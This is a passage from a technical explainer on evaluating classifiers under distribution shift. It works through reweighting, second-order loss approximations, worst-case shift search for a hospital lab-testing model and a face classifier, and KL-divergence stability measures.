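O is 1 if the doctor ordered a test and 0 if not. For a healthy patient, η is −1, and the shift s is 1 when δ₀ = 1, so an untested healthy patient gets a weight of (1 + e⁻¹) / (1 + e⁰) = 0.68. For a tested healthy patient, the first factor multiplies this weight by e, which gives 1.86.

Among 1,000 patients, the weights at δ₀ = 1 have this effect:

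| Group | Recorded patients | Weight | Patients after weighting | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, tested | 134 | 1.86 | 250 | 69% | 173 |
| Healthy, untested | 366 | 0.68 | 250 | 0% | 0 |
| Sick, tested | 366 | 1.20 | 440 | 7% | 29 |
| Sick, untested | 134 | 0.44 | 60 | 100% | 60 |

The total is 262 errors per 1,000 patients, which matches the 0.262 in the earlier table. If several mechanisms change at once, such as when a hospital tests more and also receives older patients, the evaluator multiplies their weights.

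The new distribution always has the same support as the old one. If doctors never test a certain kind of patient, the log-odds of testing them are minus infinity, and no finite δ can change that. The evaluator also has to estimate η from the records, so a poor model of how doctors order tests gives poor weights.

### When the weights become unreliable

In the laboratory example, no weight can exceed 1 / 0.27 = 3.7, however extreme the new policy is. Thams and colleagues tested this kind of shift in a simulation that also included age. The reweighted estimate stayed very close to the true loss even for large changes in test ordering. When they changed the average age instead, the estimates became more scattered as the shift grew.

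For a normally distributed variable, the weight is exp(δ × x − δ²/2), where x is the patient's distance from the old mean and δ is the shift in the mean, both in standard deviations. Suppose the recorded patients have an average age of 50 with a standard deviation of 15, and the evaluator wants the loss for a clinic where the average is 80, so δ = 2. Half of the clinic's patients would be over 80, but only about 23 of 1,000 recorded patients are that old. Each 80-year-old gets a weight of 7 and each 95-year-old a weight of 55, so a few very old patients can largely determine the estimated loss.

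Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, found that in many common settings reweighting needs about exp(D) examples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the weight under the new distribution. The estimate is likely to be wrong with far fewer examples than this and accurate with far more. For the shift in testing at δ₀ = 1, D is about 0.09 and exp(D) is about 1.1, so any reasonable sample is large enough. For a shift of δ standard deviations in a normal mean, D = δ²/2, so reweighting needs about 7 examples at two standard deviations, 90 at three, 3,000 at four and 270,000 at five.

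These numbers are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the theorem allows a margin that depends on how much the logarithm of the weight varies. At three standard deviations, one such margin on either side turns 90 into a range from about 5 to 1,800.

An older approach calculates the variance of the estimate and usually requires more data. At a shift of three standard deviations, the average squared weight is e⁹, or about 8,100. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that squaring the weights lets rare, very large ones dominate the calculation, while taking logarithms reduces their influence.

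Evaluators may not notice that they have too few examples. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against judging the estimate by the variance calculated from the same sample. If the file contains no one over 90, it also contains none of the largest weights, so the calculated margin of error is misleadingly small.

Yes-or-no variables can have the same problem when many of them change together. If 20 unrelated tests each go from a rate of 50 percent to 70 percent, Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula gives a required sample size of about 5. With 100 tests, it gives about 3,700.

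Capping the largest weights makes the estimates vary less but biases them. Thams and colleagues capped the weights at the 99th percentile on simulated data in which the shifted variables had a nonlinear effect. This reduced the variation, but the estimates underestimated the loss by more than the approximation described next.

### A second-order approximation

Thams and colleagues also estimate the loss without weights, from its slope and curvature at δ = 0. In the laboratory example one can work these out by hand. When δ₀ increases, a testing rate p rises at a speed of p(1 − p), and that speed itself changes at p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). For healthy patients, with p = 0.27, the two values are 0.197 and 0.091. For sick patients, with p = 0.73, they are 0.197 and −0.091. Putting them into the error formula gives

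slope = ½ × (0.69 × 0.197 − 0.93 × 0.197) = −0.024

curvature = ½ × (0.69 × 0.091 + 0.93 × 0.091) = 0.074

The second-order approximation is the starting error, plus the slope times δ₀, plus half the curvature times δ₀². With one more decimal place, it is

error ≈ 0.2519 − 0.0238 × δ₀ + 0.0369 × δ₀²

| δ₀ | True error | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.391 | 0.447 |
| −1 | 0.308 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 0.249 | 0.249 |
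| 1 | 0.262 | 0.265 |
| 2 | 0.308 | 0.352 |

The approximation is accurate to within half a percentage point for shifts of up to 1 in either direction, but at −2 it overstates the error by almost 6 points. As testing disappears, the true error levels off near 50 percent, because the model then predicts that everyone is healthy and half of them are. The approximation keeps rising and gives an error of 129 percent at δ₀ = −5.

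With real records the evaluator doesn't know the error formula, but Thams and colleagues prove that both numbers are averages over the recorded patients. For a shift that is the same for everyone, they are

slope = E[cov(loss, T(W) | Z)]

curvature = E[cov(loss, (T(W) − E[T(W) | Z])² | Z)]

The covariance (cov) measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. In the example, the slope depends on whether the model makes more mistakes on tested patients than on untested ones with the same disease status. Among healthy patients, it makes more mistakes on the tested ones (a covariance of 0.136), and among sick patients it makes fewer (−0.183). These average to −0.024, as before.

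To estimate the slope, the evaluator fits one model that predicts the loss from Z and another that predicts T(W) from Z. The evaluator then multiplies the two prediction errors for each patient and averages the products. To estimate the curvature, the evaluator squares the error in predicting T(W) before multiplying.

The approximation uses no weights, so a few unusual patients have much less influence on it. Thams and colleagues compare the two methods on a simple task, estimating the mean of a normal variable after a shift of δ, where the right answer is δ. With 1,000 examples and a shift of three standard deviations, their formulas give a standard error of about 17 for reweighting and about 0.6 for the approximation. This task favors the approximation, which has no bias here because the answer is linear in δ. In the laboratory example, reweighting is the better choice for large shifts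 because its weights stay small and it doesn't assume a parabola.

The approximation's error has a theoretical upper bound that depends on how much the curvature changes between zero and δ. In the example, the curvature falls from 0.074 at zero to −0.028 at δ₀ = −2, which gives a bound of about 0.20. The actual error is 0.056, so the bound holds here but is too loose to be very informative.

The approximation still identifies the worst policy correctly, because both it and the true error are highest at −2 in the range from −2 to 2. This matters more with dozens of parameters, because a computer can quickly find the highest point of a quadratic function within a distance limit, while the reweighted loss may have many separate peaks.

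### Testing the healthy and not the sick

So far δ₁ has been zero. If both parameters can take any value, the worst policy is to test every healthy patient and no sick ones. Because the model has learned to treat a test as a sign of disease, its error under this policy is ½ × (1 + 0.69) = 0.85, far worse than random guessing.

This policy leaves the overall testing rate at 50 percent, the same as in the training data, so a limit on that rate, such as the one the medical experts gave in the sepsis study, wouldn't exclude it. The same problem arises with less absurd policies that also have an overall rate of 50 percent. If doctors test half of the patients at random, the error is 0.44, and if they test 12 percent of healthy patients and 88 percent of sick ones, it is 0.13.

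Thams and colleagues show that the worst-subgroup method selects the absurd policy whenever the subgroup contains less than 27 percent of patients. For example, a 20 percent subgroup of 1,000 patients must contain 100 healthy and 100 sick patients, because the method keeps the proportion of sick patients fixed. The records include 134 tested healthy patients and 134 untested sick ones, which is enough to fill the subgroup, so every healthy patient in it was tested and no sick patient was.

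There aren't enough such patients to fill larger subgroups, but the worst case still shifts in the same direction. In the worst-case subgroup containing half the patients, healthy patients were more likely to have had a test than sick patients (54 percent versus 46 percent).

This is a serious objection to treating the result as a forecast. A subgroup of 20 percent doesn't sound extreme, so an evaluator could choose it without realizing that it permits every possible testing policy. The plausible range that Subbaswamy and colleagues used extended down to 21 percent. Their limit on the overall rate would still have allowed testing to rise for healthy patients and fall for sick ones, if that made the model perform worse.

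The objection is weaker if the evaluator wants a warning rather than a forecast. A model that performs well on an absurd subgroup will also perform well under any milder policy in the set. The subgroup also shows what the model relies on, which here is the assumption that doctors test sick people. Thams and colleagues consider the two methods complementary.

### Three rounds of limits

With a parametric set, an evaluator can exclude the absurd policy by limiting δ₁, the extra change for sick patients. Thams and colleagues suggest doing this together with medical experts. The evaluator finds the worst policy in the set, shows the experts both the testing rates and the loss, tightens the limits if the policy is unrealistic, and repeats. Their illustration has three rounds:

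| Limits | Worst policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Test all healthy patients and no sick ones | 16% |
| δ₁ between −1 and 1 | Test nobody | 50% |
| δ₁ = 0 and δ₀ between −1.05 and 1.05 | Test 30% of patients instead of 50% | 69% |

The model's accuracy under the original policy is 75 percent.

The limit in the second round works because it keeps sick patients more likely to be tested than healthy ones. Their log-odds of being tested start 2 higher, and δ₁ can reduce this difference to no less than 1. As long as q₁ is at least as large as q₀, the error formula can't give more than 0.5. A limit of −2 on δ₁ would also have kept the error from exceeding 0.5.

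In the third round, everyone's odds change by the same factor, and the overall rate can fall by at most 20 percentage points. A model that looked useless in the first round loses only 6 points of accuracy, purely because of these limits.

Hospital records can help judge a limit of 20 points. Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, studied 114 US hospitals before and after a 2015 federal rule that made hospitals report whether they followed a set of sepsis treatment steps, including a lactate test. Among patients with suspected sepsis, the lactate testing rate rose 21.6 points, from 55.1 percent in late 2013 to 76.7 percent in late 2017. The rule probably explains only part of the rise, since testing was already becoming more common. *The impact of a sepsis performance improvement program in the emergency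 department* reports that the testing rate rose 26.7 points, from 46.2 to 72.9 percent, after one such programme.

Both changes are larger than the limit in the third round, but they were increases, and in the example a decrease hurts the model's accuracy more. A decrease of 26.7 points would reduce accuracy to 65 percent, while an increase of that size would leave it at 72 percent. Neither study compares testing rates between patients who turned out to be sick and those who didn't, so the studies offer some guidance on δ₀ and almost none on δ₁.

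### Judgement and unobserved variables

Someone who prefers the subgroup method can reply that the parametric set is realistic only because the evaluator has decided what counts as realistic. In the second round, for example, the worst policy was to test nobody. Thams and colleagues say this is perhaps still unrealistic, and for a large hospital it probably is. But a small clinic may have no laboratory, and a hospital's analyser can break down. An evaluator considering those situations should keep the policy in the set and report an accuracy of 50 percent instead of 69 percent.

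The procedure may also bias the limits, because the experts see the loss next to the policy, and a developer who wants the model approved has a reason to call a damaging policy unrealistic. Asking the experts about the testing rates before they see the loss would be safer. Thams and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that, if the specified shifts leave out important real changes, the worst-case loss will be too optimistic and create false confidence.

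The subgroup method also requires judgement, because somebody has to choose the size of the subgroup and the variables that stay fixed. Its single number is harder to connect to anything doctors know, but the method needs no formula for the change. The parametric set is easier to discuss, but it excludes every policy that its formula can't express. For example, δ₀ + δ₁ × Y can't represent a change in which doctors test old patients more and young patients less. An evaluator who thought of that change could add a parameter for age.

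A parameter also can't act on variables missing from the records. If doctors order tests for patients who look pale, but nobody records paleness, the evaluator can't specify a policy of testing fewer pale patients. Reweighting then has the same problem as with the racing hearts at Hospital A, except that the evaluator can't add paleness to Z. This problem doesn't arise in the laboratory example, where the test result is assumed to depend only on whether the patient is sick.

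Real testing campaigns probably violate that assumption. Rhee and colleagues point out that hospitals usually introduce sepsis treatment rules together with efforts to recognise sepsis earlier, and so they detect milder cases. The group of patients whom doctors call septic therefore changes as testing increases. In the example, this would change both the share of sick patients and their typical test results, which the evaluator holds fixed. The evaluator could add parameters for these changes, since sickness is a yes-or-no variable and test results are normally distributed, but would then need to set limits on those parameters too.

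If inputs from the new setting are available, it may be possible to estimate the parameters instead of setting limits on them. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) does this with two parameters, one for a change in the inputs and one for a change in the answers. The method produces sets of possible answers that should contain the right one 90 percent of the time. In simulations with known shifts, the sets contained the right answer 90.0 to 90.4 percent of the time, while the standard method fell below its target as either shift grew. The simulated shifts had exactly the form the method assumes, so the result doesn't show how well it would work if doctors changed their testing in some other way.

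## Finding the most damaging small shift for a face classifier

With two parameters, as in the hospital example, an evaluator can calculate the loss at each point on a grid and pick the highest value. Ten values per parameter make 100 points. Thams and colleagues used 31 parameters to test a classifier that predicts gender from an image of a face, and the same grid would have 10³¹ points, far too many to calculate. They searched their second-order approximation instead and found damaging shifts in about a hundredth of a second.

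### Searching inside a ball

With many parameters, δ is a list of numbers. The slope becomes a list g with one entry per parameter, and the curvature becomes a square table H, which also records how the parameters interact. The evaluator looks for

max over δ of E[loss] + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ λ

Here the norm ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters, so the allowed shifts fill a ball of radius λ around the training distribution. In optimisation, this is known as the trust region problem.

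If λ = 2, putting the whole shift on one parameter can raise a probability from 50 to 88 percent. Spreading it equally across all 31 parameters shifts each by 0.36, which raises a probability of 50 percent to only 59 percent.

The difficulty is that the function is not concave, meaning that it can curve upwards in some directions, so it may have more than one peak. Suppose there are two parameters, a and b, and the error rises by this many percentage points:

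3a + b − 0.5a² + 2b²

With λ = 2, the error rises most at a = 0.54 and b = 1.92, by 10.8 points. It has a second peak at a = 0.67 and b = −1.88, where it rises by only 7.0 points. A program that starts near the second peak and always moves uphill will stop there and underestimate the worst case.

For a quadratic function in a ball, there is a way around this. Changing the sign of b leaves b² the same and affects only the term b, so a positive b always gives a higher value than a negative b of the same size. The same goes for a. The evaluator can ignore negative values and substitute u = a² and v = b²:

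max of 3√u + √v − 0.5u + 2v, subject to u + v ≤ 4

The squared terms are now linear and the square roots curve downwards, so only one peak remains and any uphill route leads to it. *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) calls this property hidden convexity. If the parameters interact, the evaluator first rotates the axes to remove the interaction terms, which works because a ball keeps its shape when rotated.

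There is also a direct test of whether a peak is the highest. At a peak on the edge of the ball, the slope points straight outwards, so it equals δ times a number μ. The peak is the highest if μ is at least the greatest curvature in any direction. In the example, the greatest curvature is 4, and μ is 4.5 at the higher peak and 3.5 at the lower one, so only the higher peak passes. *On local minimizers of generalized trust-region subproblem* (2021) credits this kind of condition to Gay, Sorensen and Moré in the early 1980s.

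The ball limits all parameters equally, but an ellipsoid can allow larger changes in some directions than in others. For example, the constraint (a/2)² + (b/0.5)² ≤ 1 lets a reach 2 but b only 0.5. Dividing each parameter by its own limit turns this ellipsoid back into a ball, so the same method works. A tilted ellipsoid can also allow larger changes when two parameters move in the same direction than when they move in opposite directions.

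Separate limits on each parameter, like those in the hospital example, form a box instead of a ball. Rotating the axes tilts the box, so the substitution no longer works in general. The worst shift may be at any corner, and a box with 31 parameters has about 2.1 billion corners. The ball is therefore used partly for convenience. It rules out every shift in which two parameters reach their limits together, whether or not such a shift is plausible.

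### Generated faces with known attributes

CelebA is a dataset of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels for 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as glasses or a moustache. Thams and colleagues used it to train an image generator that produces a face with a given combination of nine of these attributes. They could then check their estimates by generating new faces from any shifted distribution and measuring the classifier's true accuracy on them.

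They themselves chose how often each attribute appears, using a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes influence which others. Age and gender come first in the graph and influence baldness, moustaches, lipstick and smiling. Half of the faces are young and half are male. In this artificial population, 62 percent of older men are bald, compared with 38 percent of young men and 5 percent of older women.

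Each attribute has one shift parameter for every combination of its causes' values. Baldness depends on age and gender, so it has four parameters. Narrow eyes depend on age, gender and smiling, so they have eight. Gender has none because it is the label the classifier predicts, so the proportion of men stays fixed.

The classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network already trained on other images. The researchers trained only its final layer, using 12,000 generated faces. They chose gender classification because it is common in studies of bias, and say they don't endorse it as a worthwhile task in itself.

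They then generated 100 validation sets of 1,000 faces each. On each set, they searched for the worst shift with a norm of at most 2, once with the approximation and once by maximising the reweighted loss with a general-purpose optimiser. The classifier's accuracy fell from 91.2 percent to an average of 87.4 percent under the shifts found with the approximation and 88.9 percent under those found with reweighting. The approximation found the more damaging shift in 96 percent of the runs and took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 2.14 seconds for reweighting.

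### Searching and estimating are different tasks

Reweighting estimated the loss under a given shift reasonably well. For the shifts that the approximation found, both methods predicted an average accuracy of 86.3 percent, close to the true 87.4 percent. But for the shifts that reweighting found, it predicted 82.1 percent when the true figure was 88.9 percent.

Thams and colleagues suggest that the search overfits to accidents in the validation set. A set of 1,000 faces contains about 250 older women, of whom only about 12 are bald. If the classifier happens to get unusually many of those 12 wrong, a search for the highest reweighted loss will give them too much weight. Eight attributes can also shift at once, so a face with several unusual attributes can have a very large weight.

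The researchers repeated the experiment with larger limits on the norm. All figures are average accuracies in percent:

| Largest norm | True accuracy, approximation's shift | Approximation's estimate for it | Reweighting's estimate for it | True accuracy, reweighting's shift | Reweighting's estimate for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 88.9 | 82.1 |
| 4 | 81.2 | 79.8 | 79.5 | 83.0 | 67.0 |
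| 6 | 73.6 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 74.6 | 46.3 |
| 8 | 68.1 | 60.1 | 65.8 | 67.0 | 26.4 |
| 10 | 64.8 | 46.6 | 62.5 | 59.6 | 13.0 |

At a norm of 8, the approximation's shifts reduce accuracy by 23 points. Reweighting finds slightly worse shifts at that size, but its estimate of their effect is off by 40 points. The best combination is to search with the approximation and then estimate the loss with reweighting, which stays within 2.5 points of the true value at every size.

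A norm of 8 is a big change, though. Spread equally over 31 parameters, it would move each one by 1.44, enough to raise a probability from 50 to 81 percent. The 23-point drop therefore doesn't contradict the mild result at a norm of 2, and interpreting either figure requires deciding which norm is plausible.

In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) instead choose the lowest acceptable performance first, then strengthen or weaken a particular relationship in simulated data until the classifier falls below it. A breaking point of −0.35, for example, means the classifier tolerates a weakening of up to 35 percent. Experts may find it easier to judge whether a change of that size could happen than to choose a norm in advance. But the evaluator has to name the relationships to test, so this approach can miss a harmful combination that a search over all 31 parameters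 might find.

Thams and colleagues also compared one of the shifts they had found by searching with 400 random shifts of norm 2. Accuracy was higher under every random shift. This is expected with 31 parameters, because a random shift moves some in harmful directions and others in helpful ones, so the effects partly cancel. Testing only random shifts would have overstated the classifier's worst-case robustness, though an ordinary change of the same size would probably do less damage than the worst case.

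### Baldness, lipstick and glasses

The shift they compared with the random ones came from the run with the median accuracy. Its five largest changes were:

| Attribute | Group | Change in log-odds | Old share | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | Older women | +0.90 | 4.7% | 10.9% |
| Bald | Young men | −0.80 | 37.8% | 21.4% |
| Bald | Older men | −0.68 | 62.2% | 45.5% |
| Wearing lipstick | Young women | −0.62 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
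| Wearing lipstick | Older women | −0.54 | 95.3% | 92.1% |

All five make men and women look more alike. Baldness more than doubles among older women and becomes less common among men, while fewer women wear lipstick. This suggests that the classifier treats baldness as a sign of a male face and lipstick as a sign of a female one. The four baldness parameters account for almost half of the squared norm, so changing the rate of baldness was an especially efficient way to cause errors.

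The 3.8-point drop in accuracy under this shift must come from many small changes together, because no single change explains all of it. Older women are a quarter of all faces, so bald older women increase from 1.2 to 2.7 percent of the total. Even if the classifier got every additional one wrong, that would add only about 1.6 points of error.

The shift raises the share of people wearing glasses from 40 to 53 percent among the young and from 50 to 60 percent among older people. In the artificial population, men and women of the same age are equally likely to wear glasses, so this increase doesn't reverse any association with gender. Perhaps glasses just make faces harder to classify by covering part of them.

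It is less clear that anyone should expect this shift. Lipstick could go out of fashion within a few years, but baldness among older women is unlikely to double in the general population. It could be far more common in some settings, such as a cancer clinic where many patients are having chemotherapy. The ball limits changes in baldness and lipstick equally. An evaluator planning for changes in fashion could use an ellipsoid with a tighter limit on baldness than on lipstick, and would probably find a different worst shift.

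### What the generated faces leave out

The check relies on generated images. The generator was probably trained on very few bald women from CelebA, so its images of them may have masculine features. Some of the classifier's errors on bald women could come from those features instead of its reliance on baldness. Looking at the misclassified images could help settle this.

The classifier also learned from generated faces, so its accuracy on real photographs is unknown. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on real ImageNet photographs do significantly worse on images from Stable Diffusion, even before any deliberate shift. Using generated images for both training and testing avoids this problem. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) uses a setup closer to practice, in which a ResNet-50 trained on real CelebA photographs is tested on generated faces.

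The search needs only the attributes of each recorded image and the classifier's loss on it, so an evaluator could run it on real labelled photographs without a generator. The generator was used to show how accuracy changed after the shift.

Researchers can test whether generated images predict how a classifier's performance will change on real ones. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from one manufacturer's scanners. They then compared the change in performance on generated images imitating another manufacturer with the change on real images from that manufacturer. Across 18 trained classifiers, the two changes had a correlation of 0.93. The best of the simple alterations, sharpening the images, gave a correlation of only 0.30. For mammograms, the correlation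 for generated images was lower, at 0.69, and they underestimated the drop in performance. The generator's training data included images from the target scanners, so the results are encouraging for changes a generator has seen. They are less reassuring for generated images of bald women if CelebA has hardly any real ones.

The parameters, like the shifts in Wiles and colleagues' experiments, change only how common the labelled attributes are. They can't represent a new camera that makes all faces blurrier.

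The search also misses any attribute that nobody labelled, like the unrecorded paleness in the hospital example. Smiling, open mouths and narrow eyes have 16 of the 31 parameters but account for only about 7 percent of the squared norm in the example shift. With labels for only these three attributes, the search would probably have found a much smaller drop in accuracy, and the classifier would have looked robust. Thams and colleagues add that relying on some attributes, such as race in medical images, may be wrong even if it hardly affects accuracy under small shifts.

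One way to find omitted shifts is to wait until they occur. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) reproduce changes already observed in a deployed model's inputs on older data with known answers. They also separate changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the data, because an engineer can repair only the software faults. This method doesn't require guessing future shifts, but testing can begin only after the model is in use.

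### The worst shift depends on the loss

In the face experiment, mistaking a woman for a man counts as much as the reverse. If the evaluator counted only women labeled as men, changes in baldness among men would not affect the loss, and the search would use the allowed shift for other changes. The method can use this loss without modification because it accepts any loss that can be calculated separately for each image.

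Many decisions can't be scored one person at a time. If a programme has places for 50 of 1,000 applicants, a wrong prediction matters only if it changes who gets a place. A model could overestimate everyone's need by the same amount and still choose the right 50 people.

*Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (Ren, Byun and Wilder, 2024) illustrates the problem with an emergency room that has a limited supply of a treatment. One type of patient has unpredictable outcomes but almost never needs the treatment. Another type is easier to predict, but some of these patients need the treatment much more than others. The shift that most reduces accuracy on individual patients fills the emergency room with the first type. The doctors' decisions get hardly any worse, because almost nobody needs the treatment. A shift toward the second type could do more harm, even though the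 model's predictions would be more accurate on average.

The researchers then used US census data to simulate programmes for people who are unemployed or have low incomes. Each state had a fixed number of places and gave them to the people a model ranked as most in need. The loss was based on how many more people in need the programme could have reached with perfect information. The shifts could change both the mix of people within a state and the weight given to each state.

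For a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, Ren and colleagues found the shift that caused the most classification errors. Under that shift, the programme's loss was on average 14 percent of its loss under the shift that was worst for the programme. An evaluator who had searched for the worst accuracy would have underestimated the programme's worst-case loss by a factor of about seven.

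The 14 percent figure comes from one task and one pair of losses, and it probably depends on how much the researchers allowed the population to change. But across most of their models, tasks and measures, a shift found for one measure was usually less damaging on the others, even when the measures differed only in whether each person's place counted the same.

When the measure was racial inequality in who received help, the worst shift was different again. In the employment task, it gave extra weight to unemployed non-white people and employed white people whom the model rated as likely to be unemployed. The programme then helped many unemployed non-white people but gave places to employed white people, while some unemployed white people missed out.

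The worst shift is also harder to find for such decisions, because the effect of adding one applicant depends on who else has applied. The total loss therefore isn't an average of separate losses, and the formulas for slope and curvature don't apply directly. Ren and colleagues used an algorithm guaranteed to reach only about 37 percent of the maximum. In tests on groups of eight people, small enough for a conventional solver to handle, it usually reached more than 80 percent of the solver's result. For larger groups, the true worst case could be noticeably worse than the one the algorithm finds.

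## Deciding how large a shift to allow

The face classifier lost about 4 points of accuracy with a norm limit of 2 and 23 points with a limit of 8, so the result depends on the limit the evaluator chooses. Thams and colleagues also had to choose which attributes could change. Measuring the statistical distance between whole distributions avoids having to choose attributes, but it makes the limit harder to choose.

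### All distributions within a radius

The most common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the reweighting weight under the new distribution:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x, y) × ln[Q(x, y) / P(x, y)]

P is the training distribution and Q is the new one. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero if the two are identical. If Q contains anything that never occurs under P, such as Portuguese messages in the spam example, the divergence is infinite.

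A divergence ball is the robustness set of all distributions Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ, where ρ is the radius. The evaluator can define one without knowing what causes what. Within the support of the data, the ball includes small changes of every kind, even those nobody thought of. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) use balls of this general type partly because they see no reason to expect covariate shifts more than other shifts, especially when unrecorded variables affect the data.

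The drawback is that the radius doesn't correspond to anything in the world. In the spam example, the share of parcel notices rose from 10 to 40 percent in December, a divergence of 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln(2/3) = 0.31 nats. The fraud wave turned 3.5 percent of all mail from genuine to fraudulent, a divergence of 0.056 nats. Although the fraud wave was the smaller shift by this measure, the filter's error rate was higher during it, at 4.9 percent compared with 2.6 percent in December.

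The worst distribution in the ball may also never occur. A ball just large enough to include December also includes a distribution on which the filter's error rate is 18 percent, seven times the December rate. In that distribution, every kind of message the filter gets wrong is 13 times as common as before, and every kind it gets right is rarer. A holiday season wouldn't change the mix of messages that way, although spammers who test their messages against the filter might come close.

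### The smallest shift that breaks a model

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, argue that people can't usually reason about the size of a distribution shift, but can say how much error or cost they would tolerate. They therefore reverse the question. The evaluator chooses a tolerated average loss y, and the stability of the model is the smallest divergence that pushes the average loss to y or above:

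I(y) = min over Q of D(Q‖P), subject to E_Q[R] ≥ y

R is the loss on a case, and E_Q is the average under Q. Searching through all possible distributions would be hopeless, but an equivalent formula, known as the dual, requires a search over only one number, λ:

I(y) = max over λ of λy − ln E_P[exp(λR)]

The evaluator can use the recorded losses to estimate the smallest divergence at which the average loss reaches the tolerated level. The distribution with that divergence weights each case in proportion to exp(λR), where R is the loss on that case and λ is chosen so that the average loss equals the tolerated level. This makes cases with a high loss more common.

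Take a model with an error rate of 10 percent and a tolerated rate of 20 percent. The average of exp(λR) is 0.9 + 0.1 × exp(λ), and the maximum is at λ = ln 2.25 = 0.811. The stability is

0.2 × 0.811 − ln 1.125 = 0.044 nats

This shift doubles the weight of every error and multiplies the weight of every correct prediction by 0.89. Any other shift that raises the error rate to 20 percent has a divergence of at least 0.044 nats and may have far more.

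If R is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, stability depends only on the error rate, so two equally accurate models have the same stability. Namkoong and colleagues avoid this in their main prediction example by choosing a few core variables and averaging the loss over people with the same values of them, so that only the mix of these groups can change. Suppose a model errs on 55 percent of one group, which makes up a tenth of the population, and on 5 percent of everyone else. Its overall error rate is 10 percent. For it to reach 20 percent, the group has to grow to 30 percent of the population, a shift of 0.15 nats. A model that errs on 10 percent of both groups would stay at 10 percent whatever the mix.

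The researchers tested this on data from the US National Health Interview Survey. They imagined an analyst in 2015 who wants to predict whether a low-income person has visited a doctor's office in the past two weeks. The models used 396 variables. The core variables included sex, years of education, working hours and the number of home visits by health professionals. The tolerated error rate was 44 percent.

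| Model | Error rate on 2015 test data | Stability in nats |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 14.87% | 0.638 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 |

LightGBM builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It was slightly more accurate than the random forest in 2015 but less stable. On survey data from later years, up to 2018, its accuracy fell substantially while that of the other two models held up. Namkoong and colleagues found that the number of home visits had changed a lot and that LightGBM relied on it too heavily.

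This is a success, since the 2015 error rates did not reveal the problem. But home visits were among the core variables, and the measure might have missed the problem without them. The sizes of the differences also did not predict which models would diverge. LightGBM and the random forest were only 0.07 nats apart but later diverged, while the random forest and logistic regression were 0.26 nats apart but performed similarly in later years. The researchers suggest that the measure may still be too conservative for such fine comparisons. The 44 percent threshold is about three times the original error rate, more than most users would accept, though LightGBM was also the least stable model at other thresholds between 28 and 50 percent.

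In a second test, on simulated queues, a simple scheduling rule had a 2 percent higher average cost than a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning, but was slightly more stable (0.236 against 0.225 nats). The rule also did better under five specific simulated changes, such as a sudden surge in arrivals.

High thresholds need more data because the estimate depends on rare cases with high losses. When losses follow a gamma distribution, which has a long tail, four times as much data halves the error, as usual, for thresholds up to twice the average loss. When the threshold is four times the average loss, halving the error takes about 16 times as much data. Namkoong and colleagues prove that no other estimator can do substantially better across distributions with tails of this kind.

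Like any method based on KL divergence, this one only reweights recorded cases. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) also lets the cases themselves change, for example through measurement errors. It sets one penalty for altering a case and another for changing its weight, then finds the combination with the smallest total penalty that reaches the tolerated loss. This covers more kinds of shift, but the evaluator has to decide how large an error in a blood pressure reading is equivalent to, say, doubling the share of older patients.

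Yu and colleagues consider stability measures more intuitive than worst-case loss because the evaluator doesn't have to fix the size of the set in advance. This is a clear advantage when comparing models at the same threshold. But an evaluator with only one model still has to judge whether a shift of, say, 0.638 nats is likely. Namkoong and colleagues compare their approach to the debate over smoking and lung cancer, where a hidden cause, such as an unrecorded hormone, would have needed an unrealistically strong effect to explain away the link. Researchers could presumably judge this because they knew something about how strong other causes were. An evaluator needs similar experience with real shifts to judge whether a value in nats is realistic.

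### Estimating the size of future shift

Cauchois and colleagues try to estimate a radius from the available data. They apply it to prediction sets, which list several possible answers and should contain the right one in, say, 95 percent of cases. The standard method scores each answer by how badly it fits the input. It then finds the threshold that 95 percent of the right answers in a validation set score below, and for each new case lists every answer that scores below it. If new cases come from the same distribution as the validation set, the lists contain the right answer about 95 percent of the time.

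To keep this guarantee for every distribution in a divergence ball, the evaluator only has to raise the threshold to a higher percentile. For a KL radius of 0.044 nats, the 95th percentile becomes roughly the 99th, whatever the data are. This extra protection makes the lists longer.

The method for choosing the radius assumes that future data could differ from the validation data as much as parts of the validation data differ from the whole. The evaluator picks a random weighted combination of the inputs, called a direction, and sorts the cases by its value. The evaluator then finds the slice where the lists most often miss the right answer, considering only slices that contain at least a certain share of the cases, such as a third. After repeating this for many directions, the evaluator raises the threshold until the worst slice has 95 percent coverage in nearly all of them. The final threshold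 corresponds to a radius. A faster version uses regression to look for the single direction in which the scores rise most.

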